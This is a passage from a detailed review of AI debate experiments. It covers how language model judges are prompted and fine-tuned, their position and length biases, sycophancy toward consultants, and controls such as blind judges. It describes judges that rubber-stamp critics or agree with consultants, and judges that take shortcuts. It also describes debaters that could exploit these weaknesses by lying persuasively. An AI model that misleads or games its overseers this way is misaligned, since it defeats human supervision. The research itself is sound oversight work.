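| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +10.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% | +7.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% | +0.6 points (not significant) |

Debate improved on consultancy for the three judges that kept checking. The other two checked less once a critic joined, and often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. When the gpt-oss judge saw the critic's opening statement but no later rounds, it did any checking in only 16% of the transcripts.

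The pattern fits the idea that judges benefit from debate only if they verify what they read, but it rests on five pairs of models. In the two pairs where the judge did not benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its critiques had little to add. Elasky and colleagues treat both conditions as necessary, but their data cannot separate the effects of the two, because three pairs met both conditions and the other two met neither.

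Other evidence from the same team casts doubt on how independent the checking was. Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall, the share of cases in a category that a judge identifies, when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B had checked in 98% of the reviewed debates, but its recall fell from 0.875 with a correct critic to 0.466 with a mistaken one. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop. The team nevertheless concludes that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

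Looking only at correct verdicts may have hidden this, because a judge that agrees with a correct critic and then writes a plausible derivation is counted as having checked. To find out whether the derivation affected the verdict, experimenters would need to insert false objections and see whether the judge rejects them, much as Khan's team relabelled genuine quotations to see whether the marks mattered.

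The critic may also have nothing true to say. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on coding and reasoning debates in which both participants chose their own answers. Judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. Judges who saw only the answers did as well or better.

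### Errors in the reasoning and errors in the answer

Step-by-step checking can mislead a judge even in mathematics, which might seem ideal for it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that models in pilot debates often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a critic who truthfully exposed a broken step gave the judge a reason to reject a correct answer.

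The team suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems released only a few months earlier. They got the same result on these. They now favour marking schemes that give credit for each step, so that a fault in the reasoning would count directly towards the verdict.

In the later results on final answers, Elasky and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 5.0 points for the gpt-oss judge and 2.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B, with no significant change for Qwen3-4B. The gpt-oss judge had not gained significantly on code, so a judge's ability to use a critic seems to depend on the subject. But that judge did about as well on mathematics when it saw the proposed solution without any speeches. Its gain over consultancy may therefore reflect the harm done by the consultant's speeches more than any help from the critic.

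### Tools still to test

The weaker judges in these experiments made basic arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check a claim, and the gpt-oss judge hallucinated a line of code. A calculator or an interpreter would address such errors. If the gpt-oss judge could have run the program with n = 0, it would have seen the output 4. None of the protocols that Elasky and colleagues compared included such a tool, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

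An interpreter alone would not have been enough in the tree problem. The judge traced the supplied samples correctly, so running them on a computer would have given the same reassuring results. The judge needed to know which other input to try, and the critic supplied it. Experimenters could measure the effects of the interpreter and the critic separately by giving some judges an interpreter, some a critic and some both. They would also need to record whether judges used the interpreter, since the non-programmers rarely searched the web.

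Citations are harder to check than code. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on a cited page, but deciding whether the page supports a broader claim takes judgement. A second language model could assess this, but then the judge would have to trust another system whose mistakes may resemble the debaters'. Khan and colleagues also note that models learn things in training that no particular document can confirm.

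The amount of source material may also matter. The hidden stories are short enough for an honest debater to search thoroughly for a contrary passage. A debate about a medical treatment might draw on thousands of papers, and either side could find accurate quotations in them to support almost any position. The judge could not use a quotation checker to determine how representative those quotations are.

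The quotation experiment also needs repeating with newer models. Khan's team ran it in January 2024 with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. Current judges may be better at recognizing misleading prose, and current debaters may be better at writing it, so the advantage of quotations over arguments could have shrunk or grown.

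## Prompts, examples and presentation for language model judges

Experimenters can change a language model judge's verdicts without training the model, by changing the text it receives. They can ask the judge to reason before it decides, or show it other debates labelled with the correct verdicts. They also choose which answer comes first, how long the arguments are, and whether one debater can respond to the other within a round. Some of these choices may make the judge more accurate, while others only determine whether readers can trust the accuracy figure.

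### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which is called chain-of-thought judging, or write only the answer, which is called direct judging. Each token a language model generates depends on the ones before it, so written reasoning gives the judge intermediate conclusions to work from. In the uranium debate, a judge could first note that the debaters disagree about when Eddie explained isotopes, then look for a quotation that settles the timing, and then choose an answer.

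Khan and colleagues' standard prompt told the judge to reason in writing. The judge first considered the strengths and weaknesses of each side's arguments and whether verified quotations supported them, then reasoned step by step about which answer was likely to be correct. The naive judge also reasoned in writing, but the full-text judge gave only an answer. The full-text score of 92.5% may therefore understate how well GPT-4-Turbo could do with access to the story. If so, debate closed less of the gap between the naive and full-text judges than the team calculated.

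In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared judges instructed to state only the answer, which was their standard prompt, with judges instructed to explain their reasoning first. To the team's surprise, reasoning first either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. They suggest that a weak judge that works through the question in its own words pays less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

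The team's review of mistakes gives this explanation some support. They read 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winning argument. The judge may have ignored a good objection, as the team's explanation predicts, or it may have read the objection and failed to follow it, in which case more careful reasoning should have helped. Khan's team saw accuracy fall when they trained a judge to imitate human reasoning, but that result concerns training, not prompts.

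More recent experiments mostly assume that judges should write out their reasoning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told their judge to think step by step about debates on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' coding and logic debates also wrote out their reasoning, but two of the five often just summarised the critic and did not benefit from debate. Asking for reasoning may therefore achieve little unless the judge uses it to check something.

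The best direct comparison still uses models from 2024. Many current models reason at length before they reply, even if the prompt asks only for an answer, so an experimenter repeating the comparison would have to vary how much the model reasons instead of changing one line of the prompt.

### Solved debates in the prompt

In few-shot judging, the prompt contains several finished debates with their correct verdicts, followed by the debate the judge has to decide. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples affect only its verdict on that debate.

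Khan and colleagues took their examples from the human debates that Michael's team had collected. They kept only three-round debates with transcripts under 1,600 tokens. They deleted the human judge's messages because judges often wrote which way they were leaning, which could have given the answer away. Each example was the usual judging prompt followed by the letter of the correct answer. The correct answer was A in half the examples and B in the rest, so that the judge would not learn to prefer either letter.

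Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points. With more than four, its accuracy levelled off or fell, depending on the question set. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve, and its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. The team also tried only debates that human judges had decided wrongly, expecting harder examples to teach the model more. With up to four examples, these worked no better than random ones, and with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy declined.

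Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six examples, also balanced between the two answer positions, and found no significant improvement. They used different models and a wider range of tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference in results.

The format of the examples may be another reason. Khan's examples showed only a letter where the judge would normally have written its reasoning, so GPT-4-Turbo may have copied this and answered directly. Part of the six-point gain could then have come from dropping the reasoning. Kenton's judges already answered directly, so they could not have gained this way. An experimenter could test this by giving one group of judges examples with reasoning and another group the same examples without it.

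Even if the gain is real, examples may not widen debate's lead over consultancy. The examples were all debates, and seeing solved consultancies might help a judge of consultancies just as much.

### Which answer comes first

A judge has position bias if it tends to choose an answer because of where the answer appears. In the extreme case, a judge always chooses answer A, so its measured accuracy equals the share of questions for which the experimenter makes A the correct answer. The table compares two hypothetical judges, this one and a less biased one that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is A and 60% of the time when it is B.

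| How the experimenter arranges 100 debates | Judge that always chooses A | Less biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is A in all 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Correct answer is A in 70 | 70% | 81% |
| Correct answer is A in 50 | 50% | 75% |
| Judge sees every debate in both orders | 50% | 75% |

When Khan and colleagues tried to measure confidence with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, it predicted answer A every time. Kenton and colleagues report, from private communication with Khan's team, that the team always put the correct answer first when the judge saw each debate in only one order. A judge that always chose A would have scored 100% in those runs. The main results avoid this problem because the judge saw each debate in both orders and the team averaged the two scores.

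Khan's team kept letters and opponents' names out of the debaters' prompts so that the debaters would not use them in their speeches. Software could then relabel a finished debate and swap the two sides without generating new arguments. In interactive debates, human judges often address a debater by name or letter, so the team had to run those debates separately with the sides in each position.

Swapping changes both a debater's letter and its speaking order, because debater A always speaks first in the transcript. A judge whose verdict changes may be biased toward the letter A or toward whichever speech comes first. An experimenter could separate these biases by varying the letters and the speaking order independently. The distinction does not matter for measuring accuracy, since averaging over both orders cancels either bias.

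In Khan's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo and people were about equally biased when they judged debates, but people were more biased when they had no arguments to read. This suggests that position matters most to a judge who is guessing. The team therefore expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever swapping the answers changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but it sometimes stayed above 98%, so guessing cannot fully explain the bias.

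Swapping doubles the number of judgements, so Kenton's team checked whether it is worthwhile. In their single-order runs, they decided at random whether the correct answer came first. Judging in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance, so they recommend randomising the order instead. This is reasonable for a large experiment, but in a small one, chance can leave the positions unbalanced. For example, if the correct answer came first in 27 of 47 debates, the less biased judge in the table would score about 77% instead of 75%.

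Neither remedy reduces the judge's bias. The less biased judge still gets 40% of debates wrong when the correct answer comes second, however the experimenter averages the scores. Kenton's prompts also reminded judges that the order was random and should not influence them, yet many still favoured one position. The bias was stronger in debate than under the other protocols, so an experiment that always puts the correct answer first could exaggerate both debate's accuracy and its lead over consultancy.

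Swapping the positions of the two answers gives useful information about individual debates. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, and the experimenter can treat the case as undecided.

### How long the arguments are

Khan and colleagues noticed that judges preferred longer arguments while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, a second model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were much longer, so the team could not tell whether the criticism had helped.

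Researchers ran a tournament to test how argument length affects a language model judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each argued at three lengths, about 100, 200 and 300 words, which made six debaters. The tournament used 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Debaters that wrote longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. The researchers describe this as a bias towards length, even at the expense of quality. But longer arguments also have room for more evidence, and the tournament did not separate the effect of length from the effect of added evidence. A cleaner test would lengthen an argument without adding evidence or reasoning.

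Instructions alone don't control length well. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested. Khan's team therefore combined a word limit with resampling, which works as follows:

1. The prompt asks the debater for an argument of 100 words.
2. The debater writes three candidates for every argument the experiment needs. A debater that chooses the best of 16 drafts therefore starts with 48.
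3. Software discards candidates with fewer than 70 words or more than 150.
4. If too few remain, software fills the gap with discarded candidates, cutting any that are too long and marking the cut.

Consultants could write up to 300 words a round, twice the limit for each debater, so a three-round transcript could contain at most 900 words under either protocol. Without this adjustment, the judge would see about twice as much text in a debate as in a consultancy, and debate's lead might be partly due to the extra text.

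Equal length limits make comparisons between debaters and protocols fairer, but the team did not show that they make verdicts more accurate. When two copies of one model debate, both sides usually write about the same amount anyway. A judge's preference for longer arguments lowers accuracy only when the side with the wrong answer writes more.

People may be less sensitive to argument length. In one of the team's preliminary experiments, human judges read debates with arguments of either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so length cannot have made a large difference to accuracy. In a separate survey, 56% of judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

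### Who speaks last

In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes without seeing the other's speech for that round. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before writing. Over three rounds, the second debater can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first can answer only the opponent's first two.

Carro and colleagues measured the effect of speaking order in their 2025 debates on matters of opinion. Four models debated one another in six pairings, with 290 sequential debates per pairing and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates, and would win 160 or more less than 5% of the time. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

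The design makes it hard to tell how much of this advantage came from speaking second. The first speaker chose which side to defend, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own, and it often switched sides to suit that judge. When it switched, the second speaker got the side that matched the model's own opinion. The real judge had none of the described opinions and was instructed to be objective.

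That position was probably easier to defend. The same experiment found that models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 85.9% of its sequential verdicts, whichever models were debating, so its own opinions probably mattered a great deal. Assigning sides at random would show how much of the advantage remains.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates, but the second speaker could still have a large advantage. For example, if a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct debater speaks second and 65% when the correct debater speaks first, and the two orders are equally common, its overall accuracy is 75%. A judge that is right 75% of the time in either order has the same overall accuracy.

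Speaking order can still distort comparisons between debaters. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated slightly above GPT-4o in sequential debates (−54 against −60 Elo points) but well below it in simultaneous ones (−88 against −35). Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's extra reply and let the experimenter swap the order of the speeches afterwards. Swapping them in a sequential debate would put the second speaker's replies before the speeches they answer, so an experimenter who wants sequential turns has to run each debate again with the other side opening.

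### Newer judges

Position bias persists in at least some newer judge models. In the 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reading order changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B by about 40 points, but it had no significant effect on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 in the trials with belief prompts. The weaker models were more biased, as was the case with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo two years earlier.

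There is less evidence about length. The two studies led by Carro and Mester limited debaters to about 200 words a turn in 2025 and 100 words a round in 2026. These limits are sensible, but they mean the results cannot show whether newer judges still favour longer arguments.

A related problem arises in debates between a proposer and a critic, where the judge decides whether one solution is correct rather than choosing between A and B. The judge may lean towards accepting or rejecting whatever it sees. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the proposers in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, solved 73.7% of the coding problems working alone. A judge that accepted all of its solutions would therefore be right about 74% of the time without checking any of them.

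For this reason, the team used macro-F1 as its main measure. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The score for "incorrect" verdicts works the same way for rejected solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts everything would score about 0.85 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.42. Like swapping A and B, this measure doesn't remove the judge's bias, but it prevents the bias from being mistaken for skill.

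For the three judges that benefited from a critic, debate itself lowered the share of incorrect solutions they accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. They rejected correct solutions about as often in both.

Prompt wording still affects the measured benefit of debate. When Qwen3.5-122B argued before the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, debate's lead over consultancy was 14.0 points of macro-F1 with the team's main prompt and about half that, 7.3 points, with a simpler one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of any single instruction.

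## Fine-tuning language model judges on debates

Unlike prompting, which changes only what a judge reads, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers collect finished debates, pair each one with the response they want, and train the model to make that response more likely. This can correct habits that persist despite clear instructions, such as believing a lone consultant too readily. It can also teach a judge shortcuts that raise its accuracy in the experiment without making it better at following an argument.

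### Four kinds of training target

Each training example pairs the usual judging prompt, which contains the question, both answers and the transcript, with a target, the text the model should produce next. For the debate about Teena and the uranium, where a human judge gave answer A 85%, an experimenter could choose any of four targets.

| Target | Text the model learns to produce | What the model learns to predict |
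|---|---|---|
| Gold label | A | Which answer is correct |
| Human verdict | A | Which answer a person would choose |
| Human probability | A, 85% | How sure a person would be |
| Human reasoning | The isotope conversation seems to have happened at dinner, so A | What a person would write before deciding |

The human judge was right here, so the gold label and the human verdict are the same letter. In the consultancy about Haron Gorka, the human judge gave the wrong answer a 55% probability. A model trained on the gold label would learn to reject that consultant's case, while one trained on the human verdict would learn to accept it.

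Training lowers a number called the loss. When the target is a single letter, the loss on one example is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the target letter)

A model that gives the target letter a 90% probability has a loss of 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. After each batch of examples, software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss.

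A model can learn probabilities even when every training target is a single letter. Suppose the target is A in 80% of the debates that look alike to the model, and B in the other 20%. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 80%. This probability is how often A is true in such debates if the targets are gold labels, or how often people choose A if the targets are human verdicts.

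Fine-tuning a judge on written reasoning as well as verdicts mostly teaches it to write like a human judge, and does very little to teach it to reach the correct verdict. This is because the loss covers every token of the explanation. A 100-word explanation has more than 100 tokens, and only one or two of them state the verdict.

### A judge that learned alongside its debaters

When Radhakrishnan trained a Claude 2 judge alongside the debaters at Anthropic in 2023, training repeated these steps:

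1. Software drew a question at random from the 1,586 in the training set.
2. The debater model wrote one argument for each answer.
3. The judge read both arguments and gave each answer a score.
4. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward equal to the difference between the scores, and the other argument earned an equal penalty.
5. On a random share of the questions, the judge then trained on the correct letter. So did a "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

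The gold labels therefore affected the debaters only through the judge. Radhakrishnan tested both judges on 500 questions held out from training.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge trained on the same questions and the same correct answer letters but did not improve on new questions. Radhakrishnan concludes that it had memorised the training answers. The other judge's gain of 4.6 points must therefore have come from something in the arguments.

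The judge's gain in accuracy probably did not come from better arguments. Each figure for the judge averages over debaters of many skill levels, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The judge from step 50 also handled debates between unequally skilled debaters better than earlier versions did, although the mismatch still lowered its accuracy considerably.

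On 500 questions, 4.6 points is 23 more correct verdicts, an encouraging but small gain. Radhakrishnan also did not train a judge on consultancies, so the experiment cannot show whether training widened debate's lead or would have helped a consultancy judge just as much.

### Copying the answer or the reasoning

Khan and colleagues tried two targets for fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used 569 examples from the human debates that Michael's team collected, and removed the judge's final message from each for the same reason as in their few-shot examples.

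Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo to output the correct letter raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. Adding solved debates to its prompt had lowered its accuracy, so the model could learn from such debates through fine-tuning but not from seeing them in the prompt.

Accuracy fell when the language model judges were trained to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning. Khan's team believes that deliberation is difficult for language models, and that copying human reasoning interferes with learning to deliberate. The human judges may also have left out much of what they noticed, in which case a model that copies their writing would produce a fluent explanation without the steps that made the human verdict correct. Spreading the loss over the words of the explanation would have the same effect, since a model can closely match the style of an explanation and still pick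 the wrong answer.

The comparison also mixes two changes. A judge trained on letters answers immediately, while a judge trained on explanations reasons in writing first and learns to do so by copying people. To separate these changes, an experimenter could let the model write its own reasoning, keep only the explanations that end in the correct letter, and train on those. If accuracy rose, the problem would be copying people's explanations rather than reasoning before the verdict.

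### Training on human verdicts to reduce sycophancy

Arnesen and colleagues needed a judge with reliable probabilities, because they used its confidence as the reward for training debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was unsuitable without fine-tuning because it was overconfident when asked for a probability. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the correct answer only half the time.

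A judge that accepts 72% of consultants can be right at most 78% of the time, which happens if it accepts all of the honest ones and 44% of the dishonest ones. In a debate, both sides address the judge, so a tendency to agree doesn't favour one answer the way it does in consultancy. An untrained judge can therefore make debate look better than consultancy partly because sycophancy lowers accuracy more in consultancy.

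The team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 1,611 transcripts (851 debates and 760 consultancies) from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. Each target was the name of the debater the human judge thought more likely to be right, followed by the judge's confidence, from 50% to 100%. Roughly 10% of the judges' verdicts were wrong.

For the consultancies from Khan's team, the model was given only the consultant's first speech but was trained to predict the verdict a person had reached after three. The researchers did this to cover more questions without letting GPT-4's speeches dominate the data. They acknowledged that this might make the model more confident than one speech justified, but argued that later verdicts are more accurate and that extra rounds had added little in earlier experiments.

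The fine-tuned judge writes its confidence as a percentage, as in its training examples, but its confidence can also be read from the probability it assigns to each debater's name just before writing one of them. If it gives "Debater_A" 70% and "Debater_B" 30%, the experimenter can record 70% confidence in A, whatever percentage the judge writes afterwards. Arnesen's team got the best calibration from the name probabilities, which clustered near 0% and 100% before training and spread out across the range afterwards.

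This can work because human judges sometimes choose A and sometimes B in debates that look alike to the model, so the model gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability between the two names. It can learn this from the verdicts alone, even if it never learns to write sensible percentages.

On transcripts held back from training, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy. The team describes its final calibration as near ideal. To counter sycophancy, the consultancy prompt told the judge that rejecting a consultant's position was not an insult, and that it should ask whether an honest consultant would have had stronger arguments. Some of the final judge's independence may come from these instructions.

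When the team used the judge on new consultants based on Llama 3 8B, it erred in the opposite direction, agreeing with their earliest version only 36% of the time. The researchers suspect that the judge was sceptical because it had trained on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, which were better or at least different. Its agreement reached 50% only after the consultants were trained to persuade it. Fine-tuning removed the bias towards consultants like those in the training data, but the correction did not carry over exactly to others.

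Averaged over all stages of the debaters' training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. Debate's lead was nine points, compared with 22 points for the untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan's experiment (76% and 54%). The debaters and consultants also differed between the two experiments, so the change cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone. But the lead should shrink when a judge stops siding with consultants by default.

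### Telling argument from memory

A fine-tuned judge may become more accurate without getting better at judging debates. It may learn to use information about the stories from its earlier training, or learn patterns in how the dataset's writers phrase correct answers. It may also learn plot details from a training debate and use them on another question about the same story. To guard against this last problem, Arnesen's team removed test questions that appeared in the training transcripts or were about the same stories, which left 433 questions.

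Training a blind judge on the same questions controls for the other two. The blind judge can also learn anything that a model can learn from the questions and answers, so only the difference between the judges can be due to the arguments.

This control is especially important when no text is hidden. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers to each question, and two debaters argued over three turns. They fine-tuned judges on 500 debates with gold labels and blind judges on the same 500 questions, then tested both on 1,000 other questions. They ran each test debate in both orders and averaged the results.

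| Judge | Blind | Debate between copies of the judge's model | Debate between GPT-4o debaters | Debate between GPT-4o debaters, best of 4 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

Debates between stronger models raised accuracy by four to seven points over that of the blind judges. Comparing the 79.25% accuracy with a coin toss instead would have credited debate with 29 points. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate than the blind judge with any of the debaters, so on these questions it needed training to benefit from debates.

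Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning in the transcript rather than from weighing one side against the other. The debaters reasoned privately before each reply, while the blind judge was trained only to give an answer. The extra reasoning might help even if the debaters did not disagree. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of its own base model, which presumably had little information that the judge lacked. A stricter comparison would use a blind judge that could reason at length before answering, or a judge trained on consultancies.

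Carro and colleagues control for prior knowledge differently, by asking the same judge for an answer before and after the debate. This works well for people and for models without special training. It is less suitable for a model fine-tuned on transcripts, which may answer badly without one because the format is unfamiliar, making the measured gain from debate too large. Training a separate blind judge to answer without arguments avoids this problem.

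Neither control detects a judge that relies on superficial cues in the arguments. Language models trained to be honest may argue half-heartedly for answers they know are false, as George and his co-authors acknowledge. A judge trained on gold labels lowers its loss by detecting this reluctance, whether or not it follows the argument. A blind judge can't learn to do this because it never sees the speeches, so the experimenter would mistake the trick for good judgement. The trained judge would then fail with a debater that lies wholeheartedly.

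Testing a trained judge on unfamiliar debaters helps show whether its accuracy depends on familiarity with the debaters it trained on. George's team found that their trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilful. A reader of their post pointed out that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so weaker debaters were also less familiar to it, and accuracy might have fallen for that reason alone. The team replied that an untrained judge ranked the debaters in much the same way. This supports the ranking, but it does not show why the trained judge was less accurate with the weaker debaters. Arnesen's judge provides better evidence, because its accuracy rose by four points as the Llama debaters learned to debate, even though it never trained on their speeches.

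Even so, the fine-tuned judge may have learned to compare evidence more than to follow a dispute. It was equally accurate on one-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other, and two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either their debaters failed to rebut each other effectively or the judge gained nothing from reading rebuttals.

Training can also teach a judge to ignore the debate. When George and colleagues trained judges on debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the judges did not improve, and the team presumes they had learned to ignore the arguments. Doing so can reduce the training loss if many of the arguments are poor guides to the answer. Experimenters therefore face a tradeoff, since a wide range of debaters should make a judge more robust but may also make it more likely to ignore their arguments.

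### Choosing between gold labels and human verdicts

The main argument for human verdicts is that people can supply them for questions nobody has answered, which are the questions developers want debate for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had the correct answers would use them directly and not need a model judge.

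Gold labels are therefore useful only if a judge can learn on questions with known answers and then apply the skill to other questions. The plan in the Anthropic update was to train a judge on many such tasks, freeze it, and let debaters learn to argue before it on a new task. Radhakrishnan did not have enough suitable tasks to try this, and called the shortage of tasks and data the biggest bottleneck. Arnesen's judge was too sceptical of new consultants, which gives some reason to doubt that the skill would transfer smoothly.

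The argument against training on human verdicts is that a model can learn people's mistakes along with their skill. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If people choose wrongly in a random 10% of cases, a model that perfectly predicts how often they choose each answer gives the correct one a probability of 90%. The errors lower its confidence, but it still outperforms the people it learned from, because the answer it rates more probable is always correct.

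Consistent mistakes in human verdicts are worse than random ones. Suppose the correct answer depends on something never happening in the story, so the honest debater has nothing to quote, and 70% of human judges side with the opponent. A model trained on their verdicts will assign the wrong answer a 70% probability in such debates, and so choose it every time. More human verdicts would only reinforce this pattern. Training on gold labels would correct the error if the training set contained enough of these debates.

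Gold labels also have a drawback when a debate goes badly. In many of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked the decisive passage. Training on the gold label still teaches the model to choose the honest side, although nothing in the transcript justifies that choice. Over many examples, the model can learn to be sensibly cautious about weak evidence. But with only a few hundred, it may instead memorise the answers or rely on accidental features of the text. A human verdict at least reflects what a reader could conclude from the transcript.

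The contrast is also less sharp than the names suggest, because QuALITY's gold labels are majority votes among people who had read the whole story. A judge trained on them is therefore learning from better-informed people. Developers could do something similar on harder questions by paying experts to spend far longer on each case than an ordinary judge could, but only if experts can settle the question given enough time.

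None of the experiments with fine-tuned debate judges compared training on gold labels with training on human judges' answers, using the same model and transcripts. Khan's team compared gold labels with human reasoning, but these differ in format as well as in the source of the answer. Anyone with the human transcripts could easily run the missing comparison by training one judge on each set of answer letters and examining the roughly one in ten cases where the letters differ.

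### Training judges since 2025

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a weak model on debates so that it could teach a stronger one. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated whether a proposed answer was correct. The smaller Qwen-7B read the transcripts and trained on gold labels for half the questions. It then labelled the other half, and a fresh copy of Qwen-14B trained on those labels. The table shows the accuracy of this last Qwen-14B, not of the Qwen-7B judge.

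| How the weak model learned | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | AnthropicHH (preferred chatbot replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Consultancies | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| Debates, one weak model | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Debates, average of four weak models | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
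| Student trained on gold labels instead | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

With one weak model, debates improved the student by at most 0.2 points over training without arguments. Most of the benefit appeared when Lang and colleagues averaged four weak models, each trained on a different set of debates. They did not test an average of four models trained without arguments, so some of the gain may come from averaging alone. Debate also beat consultancy, but the debates had three turns and the consultancies had only one.

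The team's preferred measure makes the results look larger. It measures how much of the gap between the weak model and the student trained on gold labels is closed by the other student. On AnthropicHH, that gap is only two points and debate closes 70% of it, with every score close to chance. The experiment shows that a small model can learn something from debate transcripts, but it is weak evidence about how much this training improves a judge.

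A separate line of research uses reinforcement learning to train judges to reason. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned a wide range of prompts into judging tasks with checkable verdicts and rewarded the model for correct verdicts. The training did not prescribe how to reason, and the model learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer for comparison, and re-examine whether the responses it was judging were correct. The resulting judges outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, DeepSeek's much larger R1.

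This method avoids the problem Khan's team ran into, because the model does not have to copy human explanations. But J1 judges ordinary model responses, not debates, and its learned habit of writing its own reference answer may transfer badly. A judge that cannot see the story has no basis for such an answer. In a debate about difficult mathematics, a weak judge's answer may be worse than either debater's, and relying on it would mean ignoring the debate. Rewarding correct verdicts on debate transcripts might teach a judge when to trust its own answer, though the blind control would be just as necessary.

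Recent debate experiments have mostly used judges without fine-tuning them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems but kept the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen. They wanted to simulate a future in which an older, weaker model supervises a new one without access to correct answers. In one experiment, the critic learned only slowly to persuade the judge, and they suggest the judge may have been "too noisy and stubborn". Fine-tuning might reduce both faults, but they did not test this.

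The 2026 results on weak judges, from Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, also come from models without debate training. GPT-3.5 benefited from debates on exam questions only after fine-tuning, so the weak judges in 2026 that failed to benefit may have lacked practice as much as ability. But training would not necessarily teach a judge to check a critic's claims. If critics are right 80% of the time, a judge can achieve a fairly low loss by learning to agree with them.

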